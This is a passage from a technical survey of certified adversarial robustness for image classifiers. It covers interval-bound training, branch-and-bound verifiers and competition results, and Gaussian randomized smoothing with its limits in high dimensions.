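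### Why looser bounds train better networks

The most successful training methods use interval bound propagation (IBP) rather than tighter relaxations. IBP computes the loose interval bounds that Wong and Kolter had dismissed in 2017, and it takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

Sven Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind made the method work for training in 2018. They started with the ordinary loss and gradually shifted weight to the worst-case loss computed from the intervals, while slowly raising ε over hundreds of passes through the data.

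There are two explanations for the success of such a loose bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) credits the first to Jovanović and colleagues, who found that tighter relaxations make the training loss discontinuous and harder to optimize. In CROWN, for example, the line that bounds an undecided ReLU from below has a slope of either 0 or 1, depending on whether |ℓ| or u is larger. A tiny change in the weights can switch the slope and make the bound jump, which doesn't happen with interval bounds because they have no such switches.

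The other explanation, from Mao and colleagues, is that training on intervals produces networks for which intervals are fairly accurate, while training on other relaxations does not. In the small network, interval training would shrink the weights of the two cancelling ReLUs toward zero, where the interval bound is exact.

This also restricts what a network can learn, so networks trained purely on interval bounds misclassify many ordinary images. Current methods therefore mix an interval loss with adversarial training. MTL-IBP, one of the strongest, minimizes

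α · (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − α) · (loss on a PGD attack)

where α is a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the factor in the dual bound. The first loss is too high and the second too low, so the mixture may land near the true worst case, but it isn't a bound on it. SABR, a rival method, computes intervals only for a small box around an adversarial example instead of the whole norm ball. Melis and his co-authors replace the second term of MTL-IBP with one that teaches the network to imitate another, adversarially trained network, and claim state-of-the-art certified accuracy for ReLU networks on several benchmarks.

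None of these losses provides a guarantee during training, so a separate verifier has to prove robustness afterward. That verifier usually has to be exact, because the networks are no longer trained to suit a particular loose verifier.

### Branching on undecided units

Exact verifiers have improved a great deal since 2018, and the leading ones use branch and bound. The verifier quickly computes a lower bound on the margin. If the bound isn't positive, the verifier picks an undecided ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. In each case that unit is linear, so it needs no triangle relaxation. The verifier bounds both cases, splits again wherever the bound is still not positive, and stops when it has proved every case or found an adversarial example.

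Early versions solved a linear program for each case. Bound propagation methods such as CROWN are much faster and run well on graphics cards, but they could not make full use of the condition that defines each case. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang, Xu and co-authors including Kolter, 2021) solved this problem.

In the same small network, splitting both ReLUs gives four cases. When both units are on or both are off, the margin is exactly 0.3. When the first is on and the second is off, the margin is 0.3 + x, with the conditions x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0. Without these conditions, the minimum is at x = −ε, which gives 0.3 − ε, worse than the bound before any split. Beta-CROWN subtracts β·x from the margin, for any β ≥ 0. Since x ≥ 0, this never raises the margin, so the result is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1, the x cancels and the bound is 0.3. The remaining case works the same way, so the verifier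 has proved that the network is safe at every radius.

In a real network, each split has its own β. The verifier improves these by gradient steps, along with the factors α that Wong and Kolter had fixed in advance. The bound is valid at every step, so the verifier can stop at any time. Wang and her co-authors reported that the method was up to 1,000 times faster than branch and bound with linear programs.

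Their algorithm became the core of α,β-CROWN, a tool that won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition in 2021. The competition has run every year since 2020. It had 8 teams in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and the 2026 results list 13 tools. α,β-CROWN came first in both the regular and the extended track in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. They note that the best tools in 2025 also combined bound propagation on graphics cards with branch and bound.

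In the 2026 regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. A deliberately simple entry, which searched for counterexamples with PGD and then used bound propagation without branching, proved the property in only 544. This gap somewhat overstates the benefit of branching, because the organizers of some benchmarks had removed the problems that plain bound propagation could solve. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

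The competition also gives some idea of how far to trust a certificate. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a right one. α,β-CROWN had one result marked as incorrect, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks run with rounded numbers, so different software can give different results for a case very close to the boundary. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require tools to output proofs that another program can check.

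### ℓ∞ certification in 2026

The table compares the single ResNet from 2018 with later networks on CIFAR-10. The 2025 figures come from *Enhancing Certified Robustness*, which collected them from earlier work, and the 2026 figures come from Ladner and colleagues. STAPS is related to SABR.

| Source of the figures | Training method | Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
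| 2018 | Convex bound | 2/255 | 68.3% | 53.9% |
| 2025 | STAPS | 2/255 | 79.8% | 62.7% |
| 2026 | MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 2018 | Convex bound | 8/255 | 28.7% | 21.8% |
| 2025 | IBP | 8/255 | 48.9% | 35.3% |
| 2025 | SABR | 8/255 | 52.0% | 35.3% |
| 2026 | MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Part of the gain since 2018 comes from better verification. The 2018 figures rely on the loose dual bound alone, while the 2026 figures use α,β-CROWN with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

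Certified accuracy is still rising at 2/255, but at 8/255, the radius most work on adversarial training uses, it has hardly changed since the first interval methods, although accuracy on unaltered images has improved. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. After they tuned four methods with equal effort, all four, including plain IBP, gave broadly similar results at 8/255.

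They also found that researchers commonly tune training settings on the test images. Tuning on separate images instead made every method do worse, so published figures are somewhat too high. Kaulen also trained the 2026 networks in the table. The main experiments in that paper followed the common practice to allow comparison, so if he took the networks' settings from them, the 66.0% is too high as well.

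Interval methods no longer hold the record at 8/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods, which limit how fast a network's output can change, "the unquestioned state-of-the-art" at that radius.

Verification has become a bottleneck. On the 2026 network for 2/255, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.6% of the test images, so the true robust accuracy lies between 66.0% and 72.6%. On a wider version of the same network, it certified only 60.3% and ran out of time on 14.3%. The wider network may well be more robust, but nobody can currently prove it within the time limit. Checking the MTL-IBP networks that Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos had selected for this radius took 1,311 hours of computation. Cutting the limit to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 hours and did not change the ranking of the best networks. Kaulen, Shavit and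 Hoos recommend aiming for networks that take little computation to verify.

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters and about 150,000 input values. Its 18 problems ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image. The total score of α,β-CROWN implies that it solved some of them, but those results may be counterexamples or proofs that cover changes to only a few pixels, so the score doesn't show that anyone can certify VGG-16 against ordinary ℓ∞ attacks.

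Networks trained for certification are far smaller. The competition's ResNets for CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes) have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, slightly fewer than the ResNet that Wong and his co-authors trained in 2018. On TinyImageNet's 64 × 64 pixel images, the best certified accuracy among the 2026 benchmark networks was 28.4% at a radius of 1/255.

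## Randomized smoothing and its tight Gaussian certificate

The convex bounds and their successors track a change to the input through every layer of a network, and on large networks they become too loose or take too long to compute. Cohen and colleagues avoided this by using the network as one component of a second classifier, whose robustness follows from a property of Gaussian noise, so they did not need to analyze the network itself. In 2019 this technique, randomized smoothing, was the only certified defense known to work on full-size ImageNet photographs.

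### A vote over noisy copies

The starting point is any ordinary classifier f, the base classifier. To classify an image x, a program adds random noise to every pixel value, records the label that f gives to the noisy copy, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

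The notation N(0, σ²I) means that each pixel value gets independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The designer chooses σ and uses the same value for all images.

The noise is far larger than the attacks it protects against. On a 224 × 224 color photograph, noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 194, while the attacks have a length of about 1. An attack this small moves the center of the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. Because f receives much the same mixture of images, the share of votes for each label can't change much, even if f itself is easy to fool.

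The theory treats the probabilities as known, but they cannot be computed exactly when f is a neural network, so in practice they are estimated by sampling.

### Two looser guarantees

Other researchers had already proposed similar voting schemes as defenses, at first without proof. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues gave the first proof in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018). Differential privacy protects people whose records are in a database by requiring an algorithm to add enough randomness that changing one record hardly changes the probability of any output. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records.

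Suppose that the noise is strong enough to give this protection against every change of length L or less. If p is the probability of a label at one of the two images and p′ its probability at the other, then

p ≤ e^β · p′ + γ

where β and γ are small numbers that measure the strength of the protection. Let pA be the probability of the most likely class at the original image and pB that of the runner-up. An attack can lower pA to (pA − γ)/e^β at worst and raise pB to e^β · pB + γ at worst. The prediction is safe if the first number is still larger than the second, which means

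pA > e^(2β) · pB + (1 + e^β) · γ

A standard formula gives the Gaussian noise level σ required for a given L, β and γ. Solving it for L gives the largest L that a given σ can certify.

Lecuyer and colleagues' system, PixelDP, could add the noise to the image or after an early layer, as long as training kept that layer from amplifying small changes. For ImageNet, they trained a small noisy network to reproduce its input and put it in front of Inception-v3, an existing classifier with 77.5% accuracy. The combination had a certified accuracy of 60% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, and accuracy on unaltered images fell by 8.5 points. It was the first certified ImageNet classifier, but the radius was small, enough to change a single pixel value by about 25 levels out of 255.

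Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, obtained a larger radius with the Rényi divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For two Gaussians with standard deviation σ and centers a distance d apart, it equals α·d²/(2σ²), where α is a tunable parameter. Applying the base classifier to both distributions can't increase the divergence. The prediction therefore can't change if this value is below the minimum divergence needed for the runner-up to overtake the top class.

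Both guarantees are valid but understate the robustness of the smoothed classifier. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the differential-privacy formula certifies a radius of about 0.20 and the Rényi formula about 0.52. The largest radius that can be certified from the same information is 0.64.

### The radius and its proof

Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every image within an ℓ2 distance R of x, where

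R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian random variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. The formula also holds when pA is a lower bound on the top class's probability and pB is an upper bound on every other class's probability.

With two classes, pB = 1 − pA, and the formula reduces to

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA)

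At σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 when the top class has 90% of the vote, 1.16 at 99% and about 1.55 at 99.9%. The formula doesn't depend on the network's architecture, its number of weights or the number of pixels, so it applies to a base classifier of any size.

The proof for two classes, A and B, fixes the attacker's perturbation δ and assumes only that the base classifier f returns A for at least a fraction pA of the noisy copies of x. It then finds the smallest fraction that A could have among noisy copies of x + δ by identifying the worst base classifier consistent with that assumption.

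Such a classifier has to answer A on a region that captures a share pA of the cloud around x, but it should capture as little as possible of the cloud around x + δ. Some points favor the defender, because the second cloud is much denser there than the first, and others favor the attacker. The worst classifier therefore answers A only at the points where the ratio

density around x + δ / density around x

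is lowest. This is the reasoning of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the most powerful way to tell two distributions apart from one sample. For two Gaussian clouds with the same σ, the ratio grows steadily in the direction of δ and is constant at right angles to it. The worst base classifier is therefore linear. It answers A on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and B on the other side.

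The boundary has to lie at a distance σ · Φ⁻¹(pA) from x for A to receive exactly the share pA there. Moving the center of the cloud toward the boundary by the length of δ, written ‖δ‖, reduces A's share to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ )

A's guaranteed share of the vote stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than the certified radius, σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, an attack of length 0.5 leaves A with at least 61% of the vote, and one of length 0.64 can reduce the vote to about a tie.

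With more than two classes, the worst classifier has two flat boundaries. It assigns A to the region farthest in the direction opposite δ and the runner-up to the region farthest along δ. Shifting the input by δ raises the runner-up's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). Solving for the ‖δ‖ at which the two classes are equally likely gives the general formula.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a shorter proof. It uses the score Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the share of noisy copies that get a particular label. This score has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, meaning it can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance the image moves. In the two-class example, the score starts at 1.28 and has to reach 0 before the prediction changes, so the image must move a distance of at least 1.28σ.

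### Why no larger ball is possible

The worst-case classifier in the proof also shows that the radius R can't be improved using only the probabilities pA and pB, as long as they add up to no more than 1. For any change with ℓ2 norm greater than R, this base classifier has exactly the observed pA and pB, but its smoothed version gives a different answer after the change. The set of changes that these two probabilities certify is therefore exactly the ℓ2 ball of radius R.

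If the base classifier is linear with two classes, smoothing does not change its predictions, and R equals the distance from x to the decision boundary. A neural network isn't linear, and its smoothed version may be robust well beyond R.

Cohen and colleagues give an extreme example in one dimension, with σ = 1. Suppose f answers B between −0.6 and 0.6 and A everywhere else. At x = 0, the noisy input lands in the B interval about 45% of the time, and for any other x it does so less often. The smoothed classifier therefore answers A for every input, so no attack can change its answer. But the certificate at x = 0 depends only on A's 55% share, which gives a radius of 0.12. Certifying a larger radius would require further information about f, which is hard to establish for a large network.

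### Estimating the vote

In practice, the method uses two sampling procedures. PREDICT classifies an image, and CERTIFY also computes a radius. The user sets the failure rate α for each in advance, and the main experiments used 0.001.

PREDICT sends n noisy copies of the image through the base classifier and counts the labels. It then tests whether a fair coin could plausibly have produced a split as uneven as the one between the two most frequent labels. If this is improbable enough, PREDICT returns the more frequent label, and otherwise it abstains. With 100 copies and α = 0.001, a 70–30 split is enough for an answer but a 60–40 split isn't. The chance that PREDICT returns a label other than g(x) is at most α.

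CERTIFY works in four steps:

1. It draws a small number of noisy copies, 100 in the experiments, and takes the most frequent label as its guess at the top class.
2. It draws a new and much larger set, usually 100,000 copies, and counts how often the guessed label appears.
3. From this count, it computes a lower limit on pA that holds with probability 1 − α.
4. If the lower limit is above one half, it returns the label and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(lower limit). Otherwise it abstains.

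The second set of samples has to be new because the label that wins the first count may have won partly by luck, so reusing those votes would overstate its share. If the first step picks the wrong label, the procedure normally abstains, since only the top class can have more than half of the probability.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the same label, the observed share is 99% and the lower limit is about 98.9%, so the radius at σ = 0.5 is about 1.145 instead of the 1.163 that the observed share would give.

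CERTIFY uses 1 − pA in place of pB, as if all the remaining votes went to a single class. If the top class has 60% of the votes and the other 40% are spread over several classes with at most 10% each, the general formula gives a radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.5, but CERTIFY can certify at most 0.13. Cohen and colleagues found this acceptable because, in their networks, the remaining votes usually went mostly to one class.

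The failure rate is the chance, at most 0.1% for each image, that unlucky noise leads CERTIFY to report a radius within which g is not constant. A few certificates in a test set could therefore be false, so Cohen and his co-authors called their figures approximate certified accuracies and gave a formula for turning them into rigorous lower bounds. For 500 images the correction is about one percentage point, much less than the uncertainty from testing on so few images.

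### The limit set by the number of samples

Even a perfect vote gives a limited radius. If all n copies get the same label, the top class might still have a probability slightly below 1, and the best lower limit is α^(1/n). The largest radius that CERTIFY can return is therefore

R = σ · Φ⁻¹( α^(1/n) )

For α = 0.001, this gives the following limits.

| Noisy copies | Lower limit on pA after a unanimous vote | Largest radius |
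|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

Ten times as much computation only raises the limit from 3.81σ to 4.35σ. A stricter failure rate α has little effect on the results because the formula depends on α only through its logarithm.

With 100,000 noisy copies of an image, the largest radius that can be certified is about 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 1.91 at σ = 0.5. Plots of certified accuracy against radius therefore slope down gently and then drop to zero at these radii. The only practical way to certify a larger radius is to increase σ, but heavier noise makes images harder to recognize.

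### Training the base classifier on noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier labels noisy images correctly and consistently. A network trained on clean photographs usually doesn't. In high dimensions, almost no samples from a Gaussian lie near its center, so the noisy copies look very different from the network's training images.

Cohen and colleagues followed Lecuyer's group in training the base classifier on images with Gaussian noise added at the same σ used at test time. One reason is that minimizing the usual cross-entropy loss on noisy images raises a lower bound on an approximation of the probability that the network labels noisy copies correctly, which determines the certified radius. Training with a different σ gave lower certified accuracy, and too little noise did more harm than too much. Later work avoided this training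 by placing a separate denoiser in front of a pretrained classifier.

High-resolution images can tolerate more noise. Suppose a program halves an image's width and height by averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels. Averaging four independent noise values halves their standard deviation, so noise of standard deviation 2σ in the larger image becomes σ in the smaller one. A classifier that first shrinks the image this way gets the same votes as the low-resolution classifier but can certify twice the radius. Measured by the change per pixel, the guarantee is the same, because a fixed change to every pixel has twice the ℓ2 length in an image with four times as many pixels.

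### Results on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Cohen and his co-authors trained three copies of ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image classifier, each with a different noise level. They ran CERTIFY on 500 test images. The table gives the certified accuracy at several ℓ2 radii.

| σ | Unaltered images | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
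| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 15% | 12% |

The best certified accuracies at radii 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 49%, 37%, 19% and 12%. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. The paper's summary table lists σ = 0.5 as the best setting at radius 2. This must be an error, because no vote at that noise level can certify a radius above 1.91.

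Raising the noise level σ gives larger certified radii but more mistakes. A user has to choose σ before deployment, so no single classifier in the table achieves all four of the best figures.

These guarantees cover much smaller changes than the radii may suggest. An ℓ2 perturbation of size 0.5 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 color photograph changes each value by only about a third of a level on the 0–255 scale, and one of size 3 changes each value by about two levels. The certificates allow much larger changes to individual values when the perturbation is concentrated in a few pixels.

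Certifying one image took 110 seconds on a single graphics card, so the 500 images took about 15 hours. All 50,000 images in the set from which the researchers drew them would have taken about two months. Classifying an image is much faster because PREDICT can work with few copies. At σ = 0.25:

| Noisy copies | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
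| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

With 100 noisy copies of an image, a prediction took 0.15 seconds. PREDICT would have misclassified most of the images on which it abstained if it had used more copies, so using fewer lowered accuracy by only about four points.

### Comparison with the convex bound

On CIFAR-10, the base classifier was a 110-layer residual network, and certifying an image took 15 seconds. The best certified accuracy was 61% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, 43% at 0.5 and 22% at 1.0.

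Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with three small residual networks that Wong and his co-authors had trained against ℓ2 changes using the convex bound. For each test image, they searched for the largest radius that the convex verifier would certify. They then smoothed two networks, one with the same small architecture and one larger. The larger smoothed network had higher certified accuracy than the convex-trained networks at every radius, and the small one did at all but the smallest radii.

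Cohen and his co-authors attributed the small network's advantage under smoothing to the fact that the convex bound drives many weights to zero, while training on noise leaves the network free to use all of them. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the convex certificates are certain, while each smoothing certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false and takes 100,000 passes through the network. Even so, the result was strong evidence that analyzing a small network exactly enough to certify it reduces accuracy more than smoothing does.

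### Testing the certificate with attacks

A smoothed network may be robust beyond its certified radius, so Cohen and his co-authors tried to measure how far the robustness extends. They attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier (σ = 0.25) with a 20-step form of PGD that averaged the gradient over 1,000 noisy copies of the image at each step. Among correctly classified images with a certified radius R, the attack found an adversarial example within 1.5R for 17% and within 2R for 53%.

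For just over half of the images, then, the true radius is less than twice the certified one. The other images may be more robust than that, or the attack may have been too weak to fool the classifier on them. The second explanation is plausible because, as Salman and colleagues later explained, the attack maximized the wrong quantity, the average loss over the noisy copies. An attack can raise this average by making the base classifier extremely wrong about copies that it already misclassifies. Lowering the probability of the correct class on one such copy from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles that copy's loss but has almost no effect on the vote.

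The certificate also does not prevent an attacker from making the system abstain. The theorem covers the ideal classifier g, but a real system runs PREDICT, which abstains when the vote is close. By changing an image by slightly less than R, an attacker may be able to reduce the top class to just over half of the vote. The ideal classifier still gives the right answer, but PREDICT abstains most of the time. Using more noisy copies allows PREDICT to resolve closer votes, but not all of them.

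Cohen and his co-authors noted that a variant of the theorem could certify a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a clear lead. The formula from the proof shows roughly how much smaller the radius would be. With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.9, the top class keeps at least half of the vote within a radius of 0.64, but at least 75% only within 0.30. At 75%, PREDICT would answer nearly every time with 100 noisy copies of the input. The published certified accuracies do not include this margin, so they are too high against an attacker who is satisfied with making the system abstain.

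### Adversarial training for smoothed classifiers

Cohen and his co-authors suspected that training the base classifier to make its smoothed version robust could improve on training with noise. Salman and colleagues at Microsoft Research did this a few months later, using adversarial training.

Their first step was a better attack. Let F(x) be the probabilities that the network assigns to each class. The attack looks for the change that most reduces the average probability of the correct class y over the noisy copies, by maximizing

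−log( average of F(x′ + η) for class y )

over all images x′ within the allowed distance of x. In the earlier attack, the logarithm was inside the average, which gave the copies that were already wrong too much influence. The attack estimates the gradient from m random copies. With a single copy, it was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base classifier, but it grew stronger up to about 128 copies.

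For each training image, the program runs a few steps of the attack against the smoothed classifier, adds noise to the resulting adversarial example, and updates the base classifier on the noisy copies. It uses the same noise in every attack step and in the update, which seemed to make the attack more stable.

CERTIFY still computes the certificate in the same way, and the certificate is valid whatever the training method. Training affects only the size of the certified radii.

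| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy, training on noise | Certified accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 49% | 56% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 37% | 45% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 19% | 28% |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 12% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 61% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 43% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 22% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 7% | 18% |

Both columns use the same architectures. Each figure comes from the trained network that did best at that radius, and for CIFAR-10 the researchers chose among hundreds of combinations of settings. Some of the gain may therefore come from more tuning, especially on ImageNet, where seven points correspond to only 35 of the 500 test images. But certified accuracy rose at every radius on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the new networks' certified accuracies were also higher than the accuracies that Cohen's networks kept under the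 new attack. A better proof for Cohen's networks could not close that gap, so the new networks are more robust.

Smoothing a base classifier trained with ordinary adversarial training did noticeably worse. Such a network resists small, carefully chosen changes to a clean image, but smoothing requires it to resist them under heavy random noise.

On ImageNet, the settings tried included one attack step with one noisy copy, which only doubles the number of passes through the network. The most demanding setting on CIFAR-10, ten steps with eight copies, needs 88 passes per update instead of one. Accuracy on unaltered images sometimes fell slightly, as is usual with adversarial training. Pretraining on ImageNet and using extra unlabeled images together raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.25 to 81%.

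Salman and his co-authors also converted their ℓ2 certificates to the ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 around a CIFAR-10 image fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.435, so an ℓ2 certificate at that radius covers it. Their best network had a certified accuracy of 68.2% at 2/255 and classified 86.2% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 53.9% and 68.3% for the convex bound's single ResNet. Its certified accuracy is also slightly higher than the 66.0% that the MTL-IBP network achieved in the 2026 verification competition, but the competition figure rests on proofs that hold with certainty, not just with high probability, and some of the networks Salman's group chose from had used extra data. The conversion works this well only because the images and the radius are both small, since the ℓ2 radius must grow with the square root of the number of pixel values.

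## Why smoothing weakens in high dimensions

The radius that Cohen and colleagues derived depends on the noise level and the vote but not on the number of pixels. An ℓ∞ attacker, however, gets stronger with every extra pixel. Changing all d values of an image by ε gives a change of ℓ2 length

ε × √d

For an input with d values, a certified ℓ2 radius of R gives a certified ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph has 150,528, or 49 times as many. The same ℓ2 certificate therefore gives an ℓ∞ radius seven times smaller on ImageNet.

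| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values, d | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| √d | 55 | 388 |
| ℓ∞ radius from an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.33/255 |
| ℓ2 radius needed for an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 | 0.43 | 3.04 |
| ℓ2 radius needed for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| Smallest σ that can certify 8/255 with 100,000 noisy copies | 0.46 | 3.2 |

On ImageNet, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.33/255. Ordinary image files store values in steps of 1/255, so the ℓ∞ ball contains no altered file, though the ℓ2 ball contains some in which relatively few values differ. An ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 needs an ℓ2 radius just above 3, where Cohen's networks certified at most 12% of the test images and Salman's adversarially trained ones at most 20%. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 would need noise with a standard deviation more than three times the range from black to white.

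The conversion works better on small images. On CIFAR-10, it made smoothing competitive at a radius of 2/255, but at 8/255 Cohen's networks certify at most 14% of images, compared with about 35% for networks trained with interval bounds.

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might protect against other norm balls as naturally as Gaussian noise does for ℓ2. This is true for some norms, such as ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes. Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, gives certificates for that norm. But in February 2020 three groups released proofs that no noise distribution can give strong certificates for ℓ∞.

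Their results cover the whole family of ℓp norms. To compute one, raise the absolute change in each value to the power p, add up the results and take the p-th root. As p grows, the ℓp norm approaches the ℓ∞ norm. For p above 2, a change of ℓp size ε can have an ℓ2 length of up to ε × d^(1/2 − 1/p), so Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓp radius of

R × d^(1/p − 1/2)

At p = 2 the exponent is zero and the dimension has no effect. For ℓ∞ the exponent is −½, which gives R/√d again.

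### Adding up the pixels

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered noise that is drawn independently for each pixel value from the same symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ. Like Cohen's certificate, theirs may use only pA and pB, the probabilities of the top two classes. They proved that the certifiable ℓp radius is at most

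σ / (2√2 · d^(1/2 − 1/p)) × ( 1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB )

when pA is at least one half.

The proof constructs an easily attacked base classifier that adds up the pixel values of the noisy image and returns A if the total is low and B if it is high. The proof sets the two cutoffs so that A and B get the observed probabilities. An attacker who raises every value by ε raises the total by ε × d. The noise raises some values and lowers others, so it mostly cancels, and the standard deviation of the total is only σ × √d. The attacker's change therefore exceeds this standard deviation once ε is larger than about σ/√d.

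For an ImageNet photograph with σ = 0.5, the noise in the sum of the pixel values has a standard deviation of 194. Raising each value by one level out of 255 increases the sum by 590.

Changing the shape of the noise can't avoid this, because the sum of many independent values is close to Gaussian whatever their distribution. If pA is 0.99, pB is 0.01 and σ is 0.5, Gaussian noise certifies an ImageNet photograph against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.76 pixel levels, and the bound limits other noise of the same strength to at most 2.3 levels.

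The bound uses Chebyshev's inequality, which is loose when the vote is nearly unanimous. At pA = 0.9999 it would allow a radius 19 times the Gaussian radius. Kumar and colleagues therefore proved a tighter bound for a family of distributions that includes Laplace, Gaussian and uniform noise. At pA = 0.9999 that bound is about 3.3 times the Gaussian radius, so noise from this family can improve on Gaussian noise by at most a constant factor.

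Uniform noise does far worse. If each value gets noise between −b and b, the noisy copies fill a cube with sides of length 2b. Shifting every value by ε leaves an overlap between the old and new cubes of

(1 − ε/2b)^d

of their volume. This shrinks so quickly with d that the ℓ∞ radius is always below 2b/d, however one-sided the vote. For an ImageNet photograph and σ = 0.5, that is 0.003 levels.

Kumar and colleagues retrained the base classifier on CIFAR-10 for noise of different shapes and found that, at a fixed σ, the shape had almost no effect on pA. If the classifier had tolerated some kind of noise much better, pA would have been higher for that noise and the theorems would matter less.

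### Noise that hides a shift

Independent noise is a restrictive assumption, since a designer could add noise that is correlated across neighboring pixels. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) dropped this assumption in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. They asked how much noise of any kind a smoothed classifier needs to keep its prediction constant within an ℓp radius ε whenever the top class leads the runner-up by more than δ. Like Cohen's guarantee, theirs must hold for every base classifier.

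They first showed that, under this requirement, the noise must be hard to tell apart from a copy of it shifted by any allowed attack. More exactly, the probability of any set of images must differ by at most δ between the two distributions. If some set violated this bound, a base classifier that checked only whether the noisy image fell in that set would break the guarantee.

In one dimension, this forces the noise to spread out. Cut the line into intervals of width ε. Moving the noise by ε moves the probability of each interval to the next one. Blum and colleagues showed that no interval can then hold more than a share δ of the probability, so the noise has to cover at least 1/δ intervals. In d dimensions the attacker has many directions to choose from. The longest changes in an ℓ∞ ball point toward the corners of a cube, and at least d/2 of these directions can be at right angles to one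 another. The noise has to be wide in all of them. Adding up the requirements with the Pythagorean theorem shows that the average variance per pixel value is at least

ε² · d^(1 − 2/p) · (1 − δ) / (800 δ²)

For ℓ∞, the variance therefore has to grow in proportion to d, and the standard deviation in proportion to √d. A further argument shows that this growth applies to at least 99% of the values, not just a few very noisy ones. Gaussian noise achieves this rate, so Blum and colleagues concluded that certifying an ℓ2 radius and dividing it by √d is almost optimal for smoothing.

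The result of Blum and colleagues describes how fast the required noise grows with dimension. It is much less informative about images of any particular size, so the "might" in their title is fair. They did not try to optimize the constant 800. For ImageNet at 8/255 and a lead of one half, their formula requires a σ of only about 0.6, while Gaussian noise would need about 18.

They also trained a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a network's outputs on the original and attacked images. Without extra training data, it had a certified accuracy of 62.6% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, which they still considered too low for security-critical uses.

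### Noise chosen freely for each image

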